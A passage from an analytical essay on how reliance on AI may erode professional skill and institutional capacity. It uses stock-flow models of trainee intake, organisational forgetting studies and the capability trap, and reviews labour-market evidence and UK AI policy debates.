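The most visible requirement was teaching time, which the Academy kept small by adding three hours to an existing navigation course. The Navy's Surface Warfare School in Newport gives 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator. The difference suggests that a working ability can take much more teaching than a basic acquaintance with a skill. If students forget at the rates in the meta-analysis, then after a year without practice they will have lost about half to three-quarters of what they learned.

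A commander ordered the Navy's return to training in celestial navigation, so the change didn't depend on a few successful officers winning over their colleagues. Officers also kept their electronic instruments. The case shows that an organisation can restart training after a gap of several years, but it doesn't show that the Navy could manage without those instruments. The Navy restored some knowledge as a reserve, which is much easier than going back to unaided work.

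Flying shows why it matters which part of a skill people practise. Airline pilots often fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight. Park and colleagues cite simulator research by Casner and Schooler in which pilots' physical control of the aircraft held up well, but the mental skills that automation had taken over declined. In that research, 38% of pilots failed basic tests of keeping track of the situation. Flying by hand more often might therefore mainly restore physical control, which had declined least.

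## How organisations lose experienced staff and knowledge

An organisation can restart a lapsed skill, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation, only if it has people who can still teach it. They are part of its institutional capacity, which consists of the experienced staff, training routes, records and routines that let it do its work. This capacity can shrink even if no individual forgets anything, because people leave and take what they know with them.

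### A cut in trainees

In a hypothetical profession with 10,000 experienced members, 5% of them (500 people) leave each year and 500 trainees start. Training takes eight years and, for simplicity, nobody drops out, so 4,000 people are always in training and the number of experienced members stays constant. Employers then halve the intake for five years, perhaps because AI can do the work trainees used to do, before restoring it.

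| Year | New trainees per year | In training | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut begins) | 250 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 (cut ends) | 500 | 2,750 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 500 | 2,750 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 3,250 | 9,520 |
| 13 | 500 | 4,000 | 8,890 |
| 27 | 500 | 4,000 | 9,450 |

The number of experienced staff starts to fall in year 8, three years after employers reverse the cut, because the first of the smaller trainee groups qualifies then. It reaches its low of about 8,890 in year 13. Anyone who watched only current staff would see no harm during the cut and would see a saving, since by year 5 employers are paying 1,250 fewer trainees.

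The number of people in training gives a much earlier warning, falling by almost a third in the first five years. Later it becomes misleading, because it is back to 4,000 in year 13, when experienced staff are scarcest.

The eight years of training are a pure delay, but the slow recovery afterwards is due to accumulation. In year 13, 500 people qualify and about 445 leave, so the profession gains about 55. The gain shrinks as numbers recover, because a larger profession loses more people each year. Half the gap remains about 14 years after the low point.

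Employers who react late can also overshoot. Suppose they notice the shortage in year 10 and take in an extra 250 trainees a year until there are 10,000 experienced staff again. The extra trainees start to qualify in year 18 and close the gap in year 21, so about three years of extra intake would have been enough. But by then another eight years' worth of extra trainees are in training, and the profession grows to about 11,650 in year 29.

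A shortage may also make itself worse. If heavier workloads raised yearly losses from 5% to 6%, the normal intake of 500 could sustain only about 8,330 experienced people. Their number would then keep falling after year 13, even though employers had restored the intake long before.

### What staff know and records don't

When experienced staff leave, an organisation loses their knowledge as well as their labour. An experienced nurse or engineer knows why a procedure includes an odd step, or whom to call when it fails, and may never have written it down. Writing it down takes time away from other work. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a company that wanted a library of reusable designs and software. Engineers finished their projects sooner if they skipped the documentation, so the library never became useful enough to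 save anyone time.

Staff also know how to work with one another. Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2023), in *Manufacturing productivity with worker turnover*, found that turnover made coordination harder in the supply chain of a large electronics manufacturer. An equally skilled replacement may therefore not restore a team's performance straight away.

### How fast organisations forget

Organisational forgetting is the loss over time of what an organisation has learned from doing its work. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple reported it in 1990 from American shipbuilding in the Second World War. They treated production experience as a stock:

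experience next month = δ × experience this month + units built this month

The share of experience that survives each month is δ. If δ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing, and its experience is the total of everything it has built. If δ is below 1, the equation describes a leaky bathtub, with production as the tap.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* applied this equation to the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built from 1970 to 1984, using Lockheed's data on the hours of labour that went into each of the 250 planes. The hours fell as workers learned, and plane 112 took 226,000, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose again, even though the total number of planes built kept growing.

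A model without forgetting fits the first 112 planes well and the rest badly. Adding forgetting explains more than three-quarters of the variation that the simpler model leaves unexplained. Benkard estimates δ at 0.96, which means that 61% of the experience held at the start of a year is left at the end. Only about 70% of the experience built on one version of the plane carried over to a later version with a shorter fuselage.

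At that rate, a factory with steady output holds at most about 25 months' worth of experience, however long it has been running. If it builds three planes a month, its stock of experience levels off at about 75 planes' worth. If orders then drop to one a month, the stock falls towards 25. At Benkard's learning rates, each plane would eventually take roughly twice as many hours to build.

Lockheed's labour hours per plane peaked around 1980, when orders had recovered and the company was expanding production, rather than when output was lowest. This was probably because it couldn't rehire all the workers it had laid off. Its union agreement made the problem worse by letting staff claim vacancies by seniority, so one opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Much of the effect of losing experience during the slump therefore came later, when the company needed the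 capacity again.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Benkard found much slower forgetting than Argote and her co-authors had, and their shipbuilding result may be wrong altogether. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives and found rates that were much smaller and "may well be zero". The records let Thompson allow for changes in what the yards were building, which can raise the hours of labour even if nobody has forgotten anything. Benkard's estimate of forgetting also fell once it allowed for the new version of the L-1011.

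Steady production also makes forgetting hard to detect. Benkard points out that data from smooth military production might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting about as well as a 25% rate with some. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which made it possible to distinguish the two. But such large swings are unusual, so Lockheed's 61% is not a reliable guide for a hospital or a law firm.

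Before anyone uses the equation for AI, it needs a measure of workers' practice other than output. Lockheed's output was a fair measure because its workers built the planes. When AI does the work, a firm's output can rise while its staff get less practice.

### Why the cut looks like a success

Repenning and Sterman studied more than a dozen organisations, in industries from oil to telecommunications, to find out why programmes to improve quality and maintenance so often fail. They argue that performance depends on how much time people spend working and on the capability of the process they use. Capability is a stock that grows when people spend time on maintenance, training and improvement, and erodes as machines wear out and procedures go out of date.

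The numbers in this example are invented. A team spends 80% of its time working and 20% on training and upkeep, which is just enough to keep its capability at 1.00 and its output at 80. Capability erodes by 10% a year unless the team renews it. The manager then cuts training and upkeep to 5%.

| Time since the cut | Capability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 80 |
| Just after | 1.00 | 95 |
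| 1 year | 0.93 | 88 |
| 2 years | 0.86 | 82 |
| 3 years | 0.81 | 77 |
| 5 years | 0.70 | 67 |

Output stays above its old level for more than two years. In the fifth year, the team's total output since the cut is still slightly higher than it would have been without the cut. A manager who leaves after three years has a good record, and the successor gets the blame for the decline.

Restoring training also reduces output at first. If the team returns to 20% training time in year 3, output drops immediately from 77 to 64, because people spend less time on other work and capability has barely begun to recover. It takes about two years for output to exceed what it would have been if the team had kept neglecting training. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern the capability trap. Low capability leaves people too busy to rebuild it, and the attempt to rebuild it initially looks like a failure.

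Managers also often draw the wrong lesson. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager puts pressure on staff and gets the equivalent of six more hours of work a week from each person. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and similar savings. The other four are taken from time for training and improvement, a cut the manager can't easily see. The manager concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three.

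AI could make this mistake easier. If a firm brings in AI and cuts training in the same year, both changes raise output, and the firm may credit the whole rise to AI.

Even careful managers can fall into this trap. Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, studied two software organisations whose capabilities diverged although their technology and circumstances were similar. They trace the erosion to managers who tried to find the best workload by adjusting it and watching the results. In the example above, a cautious manager might first cut training and upkeep from 20% to 15%. Output would initially rise from 80 to 85, which would seem to justify another cut, but even without one, output would eventually settle at 64.

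The best-documented cases come from chemicals and oil. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment was running 10 to 15% less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy repairing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent them. The company turned a model of the problem into a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw the delayed results of their choices. At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants they rose by 7%. The plants that adopted it early may already have been better run, so the game may not account for the whole difference.

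At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, which used the same game, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Managers had seen the same rise in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. BP nearly closed the refinery anyway, before another company bought it in 1998.

It is less certain that the trap is common elsewhere. *The Capability Trap*, a conference paper that extends the idea to public transport, foster care, schools and health care, presents this as a hypothesis and notes that the evidence so far comes mostly from manufacturing and petrochemicals. Unlike breakdowns in a refinery's pumps, a decline in a profession's judgment isn't something everyone can see and count, which could make the trap harder to spot in professions and also makes it harder to prove.

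### Why money doesn't bring it back quickly

A firm that has run down its capacity often can't buy it back, as Dierickx and Cool (1989) explain in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*. They also use the bathtub analogy, and their main point is that a firm can change its spending overnight but not the stock its past spending has built up. Some of that stock, such as customers' trust or skills specific to the firm, isn't for sale.

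Doubling the effort doesn't halve the time needed to build up knowledge. Dierickx and Cool give the example of business students, who may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year one even if the school doubles everything except the time. Crash research programmes likewise tend to achieve less than programmes that spread the same money over more years. In the profession above, employers could double the number of trainees in a single year, but those trainees would still need eight years to gain eight years' experience.

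A stock of experienced people is also harder to build from a low level, because trainees need experienced people to teach and supervise them. In year 13 the profession has 2.2 experienced people for each trainee, down from 2.5 at the start, which is manageable. If the intake had been zero for twenty years, the number of experienced people would eventually have fallen to about 3,700, fewer than the 4,000 trainees they would have to teach once the intake was restored.

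Dierickx and Cool add that one stock may depend on another. A firm with few service staff, for example, hears less from its customers and so has fewer ideas for new products. Similarly, if preparing to teach prompts a hospital's senior staff to revise its written procedures, those procedures might go out of date once the hospital stops training juniors.

An individual firm can hire experienced people from its competitors, which works as long as only a few firms need to do it. Such hiring doesn't add to the number of experienced people in the profession, so it can't make up for a cut that most employers made together.

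The old capacity may also stop being worth rebuilding. Dierickx and Cool describe how Xerox's large network of repair staff protected its position in photocopiers until Canon designed machines that needed much less service. The network then lost much of its value, and a rival that had spent years copying it would have wasted the money. If AI can reliably do what experienced staff now do, employers are right to take on fewer trainees. But the trainees they turn away today would have qualified eight years from now, so employers have to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

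### Hiring of juniors

Employers have a reason to train too few people even without AI. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that a firm can't expect to recover the cost of teaching general skills, because a trained worker can take them to another employer. In Becker's account, trainees pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learn. They can do this partly because they do useful routine work. If AI does that work cheaply, trainees have less to offer in exchange for being taught.

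Some American evidence fits this concern. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations since generative AI came into wide use, with no such decline among older workers. That year, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI had reduced junior employment compared with other firms, mostly by hiring fewer people.

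By contrast, a 2025 Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. It linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. An average across all workers could hide a loss for the youngest, but the result is evidence against a large general effect in the first two years.

The American declines may have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Software is highly exposed to AI and sensitive to borrowing costs, so either could have produced much the same pattern there. Comparing young and older workers in the same firm helps separate the two, but a firm short of money for any reason may stop hiring juniors before it dismisses anyone.

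A given fall in intake has the same effect on the later number of experienced people, whatever its cause. If the intake in the earlier example fell permanently by 13%, the number of experienced people would not change for eight years. After sixteen years it would be down by only about 4%, to 9,570, and it would eventually settle at 8,700. The cause does affect the choice of remedy, because a fall due to interest rates might reverse when borrowing gets cheaper, whereas one due to AI would probably continue as AI improves.

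AI might also increase the number of experienced staff by helping juniors improve faster. Singh and colleagues mention customer support research in which AI raised productivity mainly among less experienced staff. If AI cut training in the profession from eight years to six, two years' worth of trainees, or 1,000 people, would qualify early. That one-off gain would make up for most of the 1,250 people employers didn't take on, but only if the juniors were learning rather than just producing more with help.

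### Lost ability inside firms

Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group, in which about half of business leaders said they were already seeing deskilling. More than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years.

These impressions could be wrong in either direction. A leader who has read about deskilling may see it in every mistake by a junior, while another may miss it because the work still arrives on time. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists "capability erosion" as one of six risks that recur across health care, journalism, education and other fields. The review sorts problems that other researchers have raised and doesn't estimate how common or severe they are.

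The fall in unaided detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres is closer to a measurement, but it concerns individual doctors over three months. It doesn't show whether the centres could still train new doctors, or cope if several senior ones left. To show that an organisation has lost capacity, someone would need to test how quickly and accurately its teams do a job without AI, and repeat the test over several years. Benkard could detect forgetting at Lockheed only because the company had recorded the hours spent on every plane. A firm that starts keeping such records after adopting AI will have nothing to compare them with, unless it can find similar teams that still work without AI.

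Du Pont's managers knew that they were busy and that repairs were expensive, but they learned how far the company had fallen behind only when they compared its plants with other companies'. If every firm in an industry adopts AI and cuts training at about the same time, there may be no better firm left to compare with.

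## Whether people make the same error about AI

Managers who cannot compare their firm with a better-staffed one must judge for themselves how their employees' skills will change. Any of three beliefs could persuade them that it is safe to wait, but the earlier examples contradict all three.

| Name | Belief | In the earlier examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation heuristic | Skills are safe once AI use levels off | After AI's share of the work freezes at 60%, skill falls from 0.75 to 0.40 |
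| Ignored delay | Any loss will show at once | After employers halve their intake of trainees, the number of experienced staff holds steady for eight years |
| Overrated refill | People can quickly retrain whatever they lose | Twenty-two years after employers restore the intake, half of the worst shortage remains |

Only the correlation heuristic is stock-flow failure. Someone who ignores delay may know that staff numbers depend on how many people join and leave, but forget that today's trainees won't be experienced for eight years. Someone who overrates refill understands the rule but overestimates how fast people learn.

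Of the three mistakes, overestimating how quickly lost skill can be restored probably matters most to the decision. A person who correctly expects skill to keep falling, but thinks three months of practice would restore it, has little reason to act early. If retraining really were that quick, the other two mistakes would do little harm, because people could undo the loss soon after noticing it. Expecting a quick recovery is also the hardest of the three to call a mistake, because recovery times vary. A lapsed habit might return within weeks, whereas a profession that has trained too few people needs years to recover.

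### The nearest evidence

No published experiment seems to have tested any of these beliefs about AI, skills or staffing. AI researchers have paid little attention to skill loss. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found 10 on threats to thinking and mental health, and none on deskilling. More work exists than this search found, because psychologists and education researchers mostly publish elsewhere.

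The closest thing to a test of the correlation heuristic at work comes from medicine. In *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010) gave versions of the department store task to 180 medical students and 180 students of other subjects. Every version used the same graph, but four replaced the shoppers with something medical, such as fluid that enters a patient through a drip and leaves as urine. About 30 people from each group did each version. More than 90% of both groups could say when the flows peaked, but far fewer could say when the stock did.

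| What accumulates | Medical students: right about the peak | Other students: right about the peak |
|---|---|---|
| People in a store | 69% | 27% |
| Body weight | 47% | 30% |
| Fluid in the body | 33% | 3% |
| Bone | 14% | 13% |
| Body temperature | 7% | 3% |
| Blood glucose | 6% | 0% |

The medical students did best on the problems that needed the least medicine, and those with more years of training did no better than beginners. But they averaged only a year and a half of medical school, so they were hardly experts. Some of the medical versions may also be poor tests. The glucose problem treats insulin production as if it were an outflow of glucose, so a student who knows how insulin works might reasonably hesitate.

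The result suggests that a hospital manager who is familiar with staffing could still make the error. But scores on a single graph ranged from 6% to 69% among the medical students alone, so nobody can predict how people would do on a staffing version. They might do fairly well, since nurses joining and leaving a hospital are much like shoppers entering and leaving a store.

There is more evidence on whether people notice a loss of skill when it happens. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed news items with an AI that helped them judge what was true. The researchers classed 27% of them as reporting that they had become better at detecting misinformation while their measured performance got worse. They got worse at spotting false items, while their judgment of true ones stayed about the same. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*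 (2026) describes experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's logical reasoning scores, but people overestimated how well they had done.

An employer who judges staff by their work with AI can make a similar mistake. In the logic-puzzle study described earlier, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, predictions of people's later unaided scores based on their scores with AI were too high by an average of 0.22 on the study's reward scale. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports a gap in unaided performance in one of Liu's trials, which used fraction problems. After the researchers removed the AI without warning, people who had used it solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. Someone who saw only the first group's work with AI would have missed this gap.

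Self-reports may understate the loss too. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed, and often play down the decay because admitting it looks bad. But the studies of performance are about how well people judge their current ability. They give some reason to think a loss can go unnoticed while AI is available, but they don't show what people expect to happen after AI use stops growing.

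Whether people overestimate how readily a depleted stock refills is harder to say, because surveys don't seem to have asked whether reliance on AI is reversible. The closest question is in *AI and the Future of Work* (Policy Institute at King's College London, 2026), which asked 2,000 people in the UK what would follow if AI led to widespread job losses. Half expected something worse than a normal recession, because AI would keep taking jobs before workers could recover. Only 15% expected a painful but temporary downturn, and 10% thought the result would be better than a normal recession. The other 25% didn't know.

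The British public therefore doesn't seem to take a quick recovery for granted. Employers, who decide how many trainees to hire, were more hopeful, with 39% expecting something worse than a normal recession and 31% something better. But each answer combined a forecast with a reason for it, so some people may have chosen the gloomiest answer mainly because they dislike AI. In the same poll, 41% said they were afraid of AI.

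### Positions on waiting in AI policy

Most reasons people give for or against waiting on AI have nothing to do with stocks and flows. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the best-known arguments against waiting. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, these systems could gradually stop serving people, even if no AI tries to seize power.

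Their argument would hold even if everybody understood accumulation. Managers who know that their staff are losing skill may still hand more work to AI because their competitors do. Kulveit and colleagues expect a delay, since a booming economy could hide people's loss of influence. They also doubt that people could reverse the process after losing much of the economic and political power needed to do so. They therefore reject the assumptions behind wait-and-see, but mainly because of incentives.

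One mechanism, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, is closer to the bathtub. People who expect AI to take over a task invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. The inflow of skill then drops before AI can do the work. There is a hint of this in the King's College London poll, where 16% of parents of 11-to-29-year-olds had discouraged their child from a career or subject because AI might replace it. If those children learn another skilled job instead, the skill has moved to another occupation rather than disappeared.

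Kulveit and colleagues want better measures of human influence, but several of the measures they propose track how much people have handed over to AI. Examples are AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Both could level off while people's ability to take those decisions back kept falling. Anyone who relied on such figures alone could easily apply the correlation heuristic and conclude that this ability had levelled off too.

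*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario and points out that it assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters less to concerns about lost skill than to concerns that AI will replace nearly all human work. People's skills can keep declining after AI stops improving, though only to the level that their current use of AI would sustain.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly enough for people to adapt, though they describe this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. Narayanan's slides, in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish between inventing a method, building products on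 it, and the spread of those products through society. A new model can therefore be impressive long before it changes how most people work.

The simple skill equation partly supports their view. If AI's share of the work took thirty years instead of six to reach 60%, skill would be at 0.50 when AI use stopped growing, and would then fall by only another 0.10 instead of 0.35. The correlation heuristic would do little harm because most of the loss would have happened before AI use levelled off. Skill would still end up at 0.40, though. Slow adoption gives people time to notice the decline, but they have to test unaided skill to see it and then act on it.

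It isn't clear that adoption is slow. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right, because skill depends on how much of their work people hand over, and the number of users is weak evidence of that. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also warn readers against adopting their thesis because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing.

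Someone could accept their argument and still want to protect trainee places now. According to a review in Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, they oppose early laws against superintelligence because such laws would probably aim at the wrong target, but their argument doesn't extend to the harms of present and near-future AI, including labour displacement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. If so, more time may not be enough, because workers who lose one skilled job may find no new one to train for.

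The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes neither side so firmly. Its 2025 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when it comes. This is again the problem of option value, and it involves no mistake about accumulation. The dilemma is milder for skill loss than for many other risks, because employers can start testing unaided skill without a new law.

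British ministers have given at least three reasons for holding back on a general AI law. According to Computer Weekly's *No UK AI legislation until timing is right, says Donelan*, Michelle Donelan, then digital secretary, said in December 2023 that the government would not legislate until it understood the technology better, and would build up its capacity to regulate in the meantime. That is close to the economists' case for waiting, and whether it was right depends on how much the government learned and how much harm built up.

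By June 2026 the reason had changed. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Holmes attacked the government's approach as "wait-and-see". The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that AI has many different uses and that existing regulators understand the sectors they oversee. Her argument was about who should regulate AI rather than when.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has argued that Britain relies on the most advanced American systems and that extra rules could make them harder to get (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he also doubts a domestic law would work.

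These ministers don't all think the danger is small. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has suggested he is worried that AI could lead to human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). In a letter to a parliamentary committee, he said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He has also said he would look at compulsory testing if circumstances changed (ITPro, *Reports*).

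Keeping options open is sensible only if the government can use them in time, and ministers may be ignoring how long it takes to pass a law once the evidence is in. In the Lords debate, Lord Harper, who favours a light approach, warned against still discussing an AI law in seven years' time, as happened with the Online Safety Act. Baroness Harding feared a repeat of social media, where years of inaction and harm led to calls for a ban.

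None of the ministers' reasons depends on the correlation heuristic. But the ministers were mostly discussing dangerous models and sector rules, not the gradual loss of skill. A minister could have good reasons for not regulating AI developers and still be wrong about what will happen to the supply of experienced nurses.

### How far the comparison with carbon holds

Carbon is conserved, so scientists can estimate how much people emit and how much the oceans and land absorb, then check those estimates against the amount in the air. Researchers can't check estimates of learning and forgetting this way, because skill isn't conserved. A surgeon who teaches a trainee loses no skill by doing so, and skill that people forget doesn't go anywhere else. Researchers usually infer learning and forgetting from changes in skill itself, so if they overestimate both, the errors can cancel without anyone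 noticing.

Mass balance still applies to skill, because skill is gained and lost, but it is less useful when nobody can measure the gains and losses separately. For staff numbers, payrolls record both the people who join and the people who leave. The comparison with carbon is therefore stronger for the number of experienced staff than for skill, although staff numbers don't measure how good people are at their jobs.

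Skill also has no agreed unit like parts per million. Singh and colleagues suggest that firms set aside some tasks for people to do without AI. A drop in performance on these tasks after heavy reliance on AI would help estimate how fast skill erodes, and a rise after hands-on work would help estimate how fast it grows. Records of AI use can't replace these tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* distinguishes how a developer sets up an AI, for example to give hints instead of answers, from who does the thinking, and people build skill only when they do the thinking themselves.

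A tonne of CO2 causes warming whoever emits it, but losing a skill does harm only if someone still needs that skill. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives the examples of archers, scribes and secretaries, whose work disappeared while society gained. Nobody needed archery to tell whether a gun had hit its target, but a doctor needs diagnostic skill to notice that an AI's diagnosis is wrong, at least until another system can catch the error more reliably.

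Unlike a power station, AI can also refill the stock it drains. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters, found both effects in one occupation. Some recruiters used ChatGPT to learn about technologies they had to discuss with applicants, while others were losing skill at assessing applicants, the core of their work. This is a good reason to doubt that more use of AI always means less skill. AI may also make fast retraining more realistic than it used to be, so people who seem to overestimate how quickly skills can be rebuilt could turn out to be right.

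But using AI doesn't automatically rebuild people's skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites an OECD review of several studies in which people did better while they had generative AI, but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access. The instructors in the trial across 19 universities got good results from tools they designed to make students think. A firm that buys AI to finish work faster has less reason to want tools like these.

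Another difference is that people can't feel CO2 rising by two parts per million, but some AI users feel their abilities slipping. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who depended on chatbots described their abilities wasting away and doubted they could succeed without one. Some of the junior recruiters feared they could no longer do parts of their job unaided. *US workers fear AI dependence more than job losses* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 full-time American workers in which 74% were more concerned about becoming too dependent on AI than about falling behind in adopting it. The question compared two worries, so the result doesn't show how many workers were seriously worried about either.

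Tsim and colleagues similarly consider deskilling in medical training the most visible kind of harm to skill, because people who once passed a test begin to do worse on it. They also consider it the simplest to treat in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. This is a reasonable case for waiting wherever people take regular tests without AI. Most jobs have no such tests, and people's sense of their own skill is a poor substitute. The people who thought they had become better at spotting misinformation had become worse, and others may feel rusty when they have lost no skill.

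People can also worry about a loss without understanding how it will develop. Most of the online students who wanted strong action on climate change, for example, failed the climate stabilization task.

The strongest objection to the comparison is that there is little evidence that relying on AI erodes people's skills. Scientists have measured CO2 in the air for decades, whereas *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists one contested study of colonoscopy, a parallel with aviation, and some small or correlational findings. As counterevidence, it mentions the generally good record of earlier technologies and a randomised trial in which the same kind of colonoscopy software didn't help doctors find more growths, which makes it less obvious why they would come to depend on it. The case for waiting is therefore better for AI than for carbon because there is more to learn, though people will learn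 it only if someone measures unaided skill in the meantime.

### A staffing version of the climate task

Researchers could test whether people make the same error about AI by adapting the climate stabilization task. Staffing would be a better stock to use in the task than skill, because people can count who joins and leaves.

Participants would read that a profession has 10,000 experienced members, and that 500 leave each year but only 400 join because AI now does much of the work juniors used to do. A graph would show the number of experienced members falling gradually to 9,000 over twenty years and then staying there. Participants would draw how many people must join and leave each year to produce that path.

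In a correct drawing, the lines for people joining and people leaving meet. If 500 people keep leaving each year, the number joining could rise in a straight line from 400 to 500 over the twenty years, and the profession would lose exactly 1,000 members. Someone using the correlation heuristic would draw the number joining as falling along with the number of members, perhaps from 400 to 360, and then leveling off. The profession would then have about 7,500 members after twenty years and still be losing 140 a year.

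Other participants would see the number of members rise to 10,500 and level off. For this to happen, the number joining must jump above 500 and then return to it. Someone who just copied the curve would also draw an increase, though a much smaller one than is needed. If far more people got the direction right for the rising path than for the falling one, they would probably be copying the curve, as the MIT students seem to have done with CO2. Some groups should see the same graphs with a budget cut in place of AI, and others the original CO2 task, to show whether the subject matters.

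Short questions could then test the three beliefs separately. For the questions about trainees, participants would also learn that 5% of experienced staff leave each year and that the usual intake exactly replaces them.

| Belief | Question | Correct answer | Mistaken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation heuristic | Someone's skill score is 75. Practice adds 2 points a year and disuse removes 9. Their AI use has just stopped growing. What will the score be next year? | About 68 | 75 |
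| Ignored delay | Employers halve their intake of trainees today, and training takes eight years. When will the number of experienced staff start to fall? | In eight years | Within a year or two |
| Overrated refill | Employers restore the intake after five years. How much later will the shortage have shrunk to half its worst level? | About 22 years | About five years |

The policy question should not mention cost or uncertainty, which made the climate polls hard to interpret. Respondents could say whether employers should have to keep a minimum number of trainee places from this year, only once shortages appear, or not at all. Separate questions would cover how much people would pay for this and how likely they think AI is to replace experienced staff. The sample should include both employers and workers, and both people who like AI and people who fear it.

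To test whether the error affects policy views, the researchers would have some participants discuss accumulation before the policy question and others discuss an unrelated topic, as in the climate experiment proposed earlier.

They should also vary what participants assume about the future. Half would assume that the profession will still need experienced people in twenty years, and half that AI will be able to do all of those people's work by then. If this assumption changed answers much more than the discussion did, support for waiting would depend mainly on what people expect from AI. If misjudging accumulation also contributes to that support, the discussion should raise support for trainee places mostly in the first group, because the second group has a good reason to let the numbers fall.
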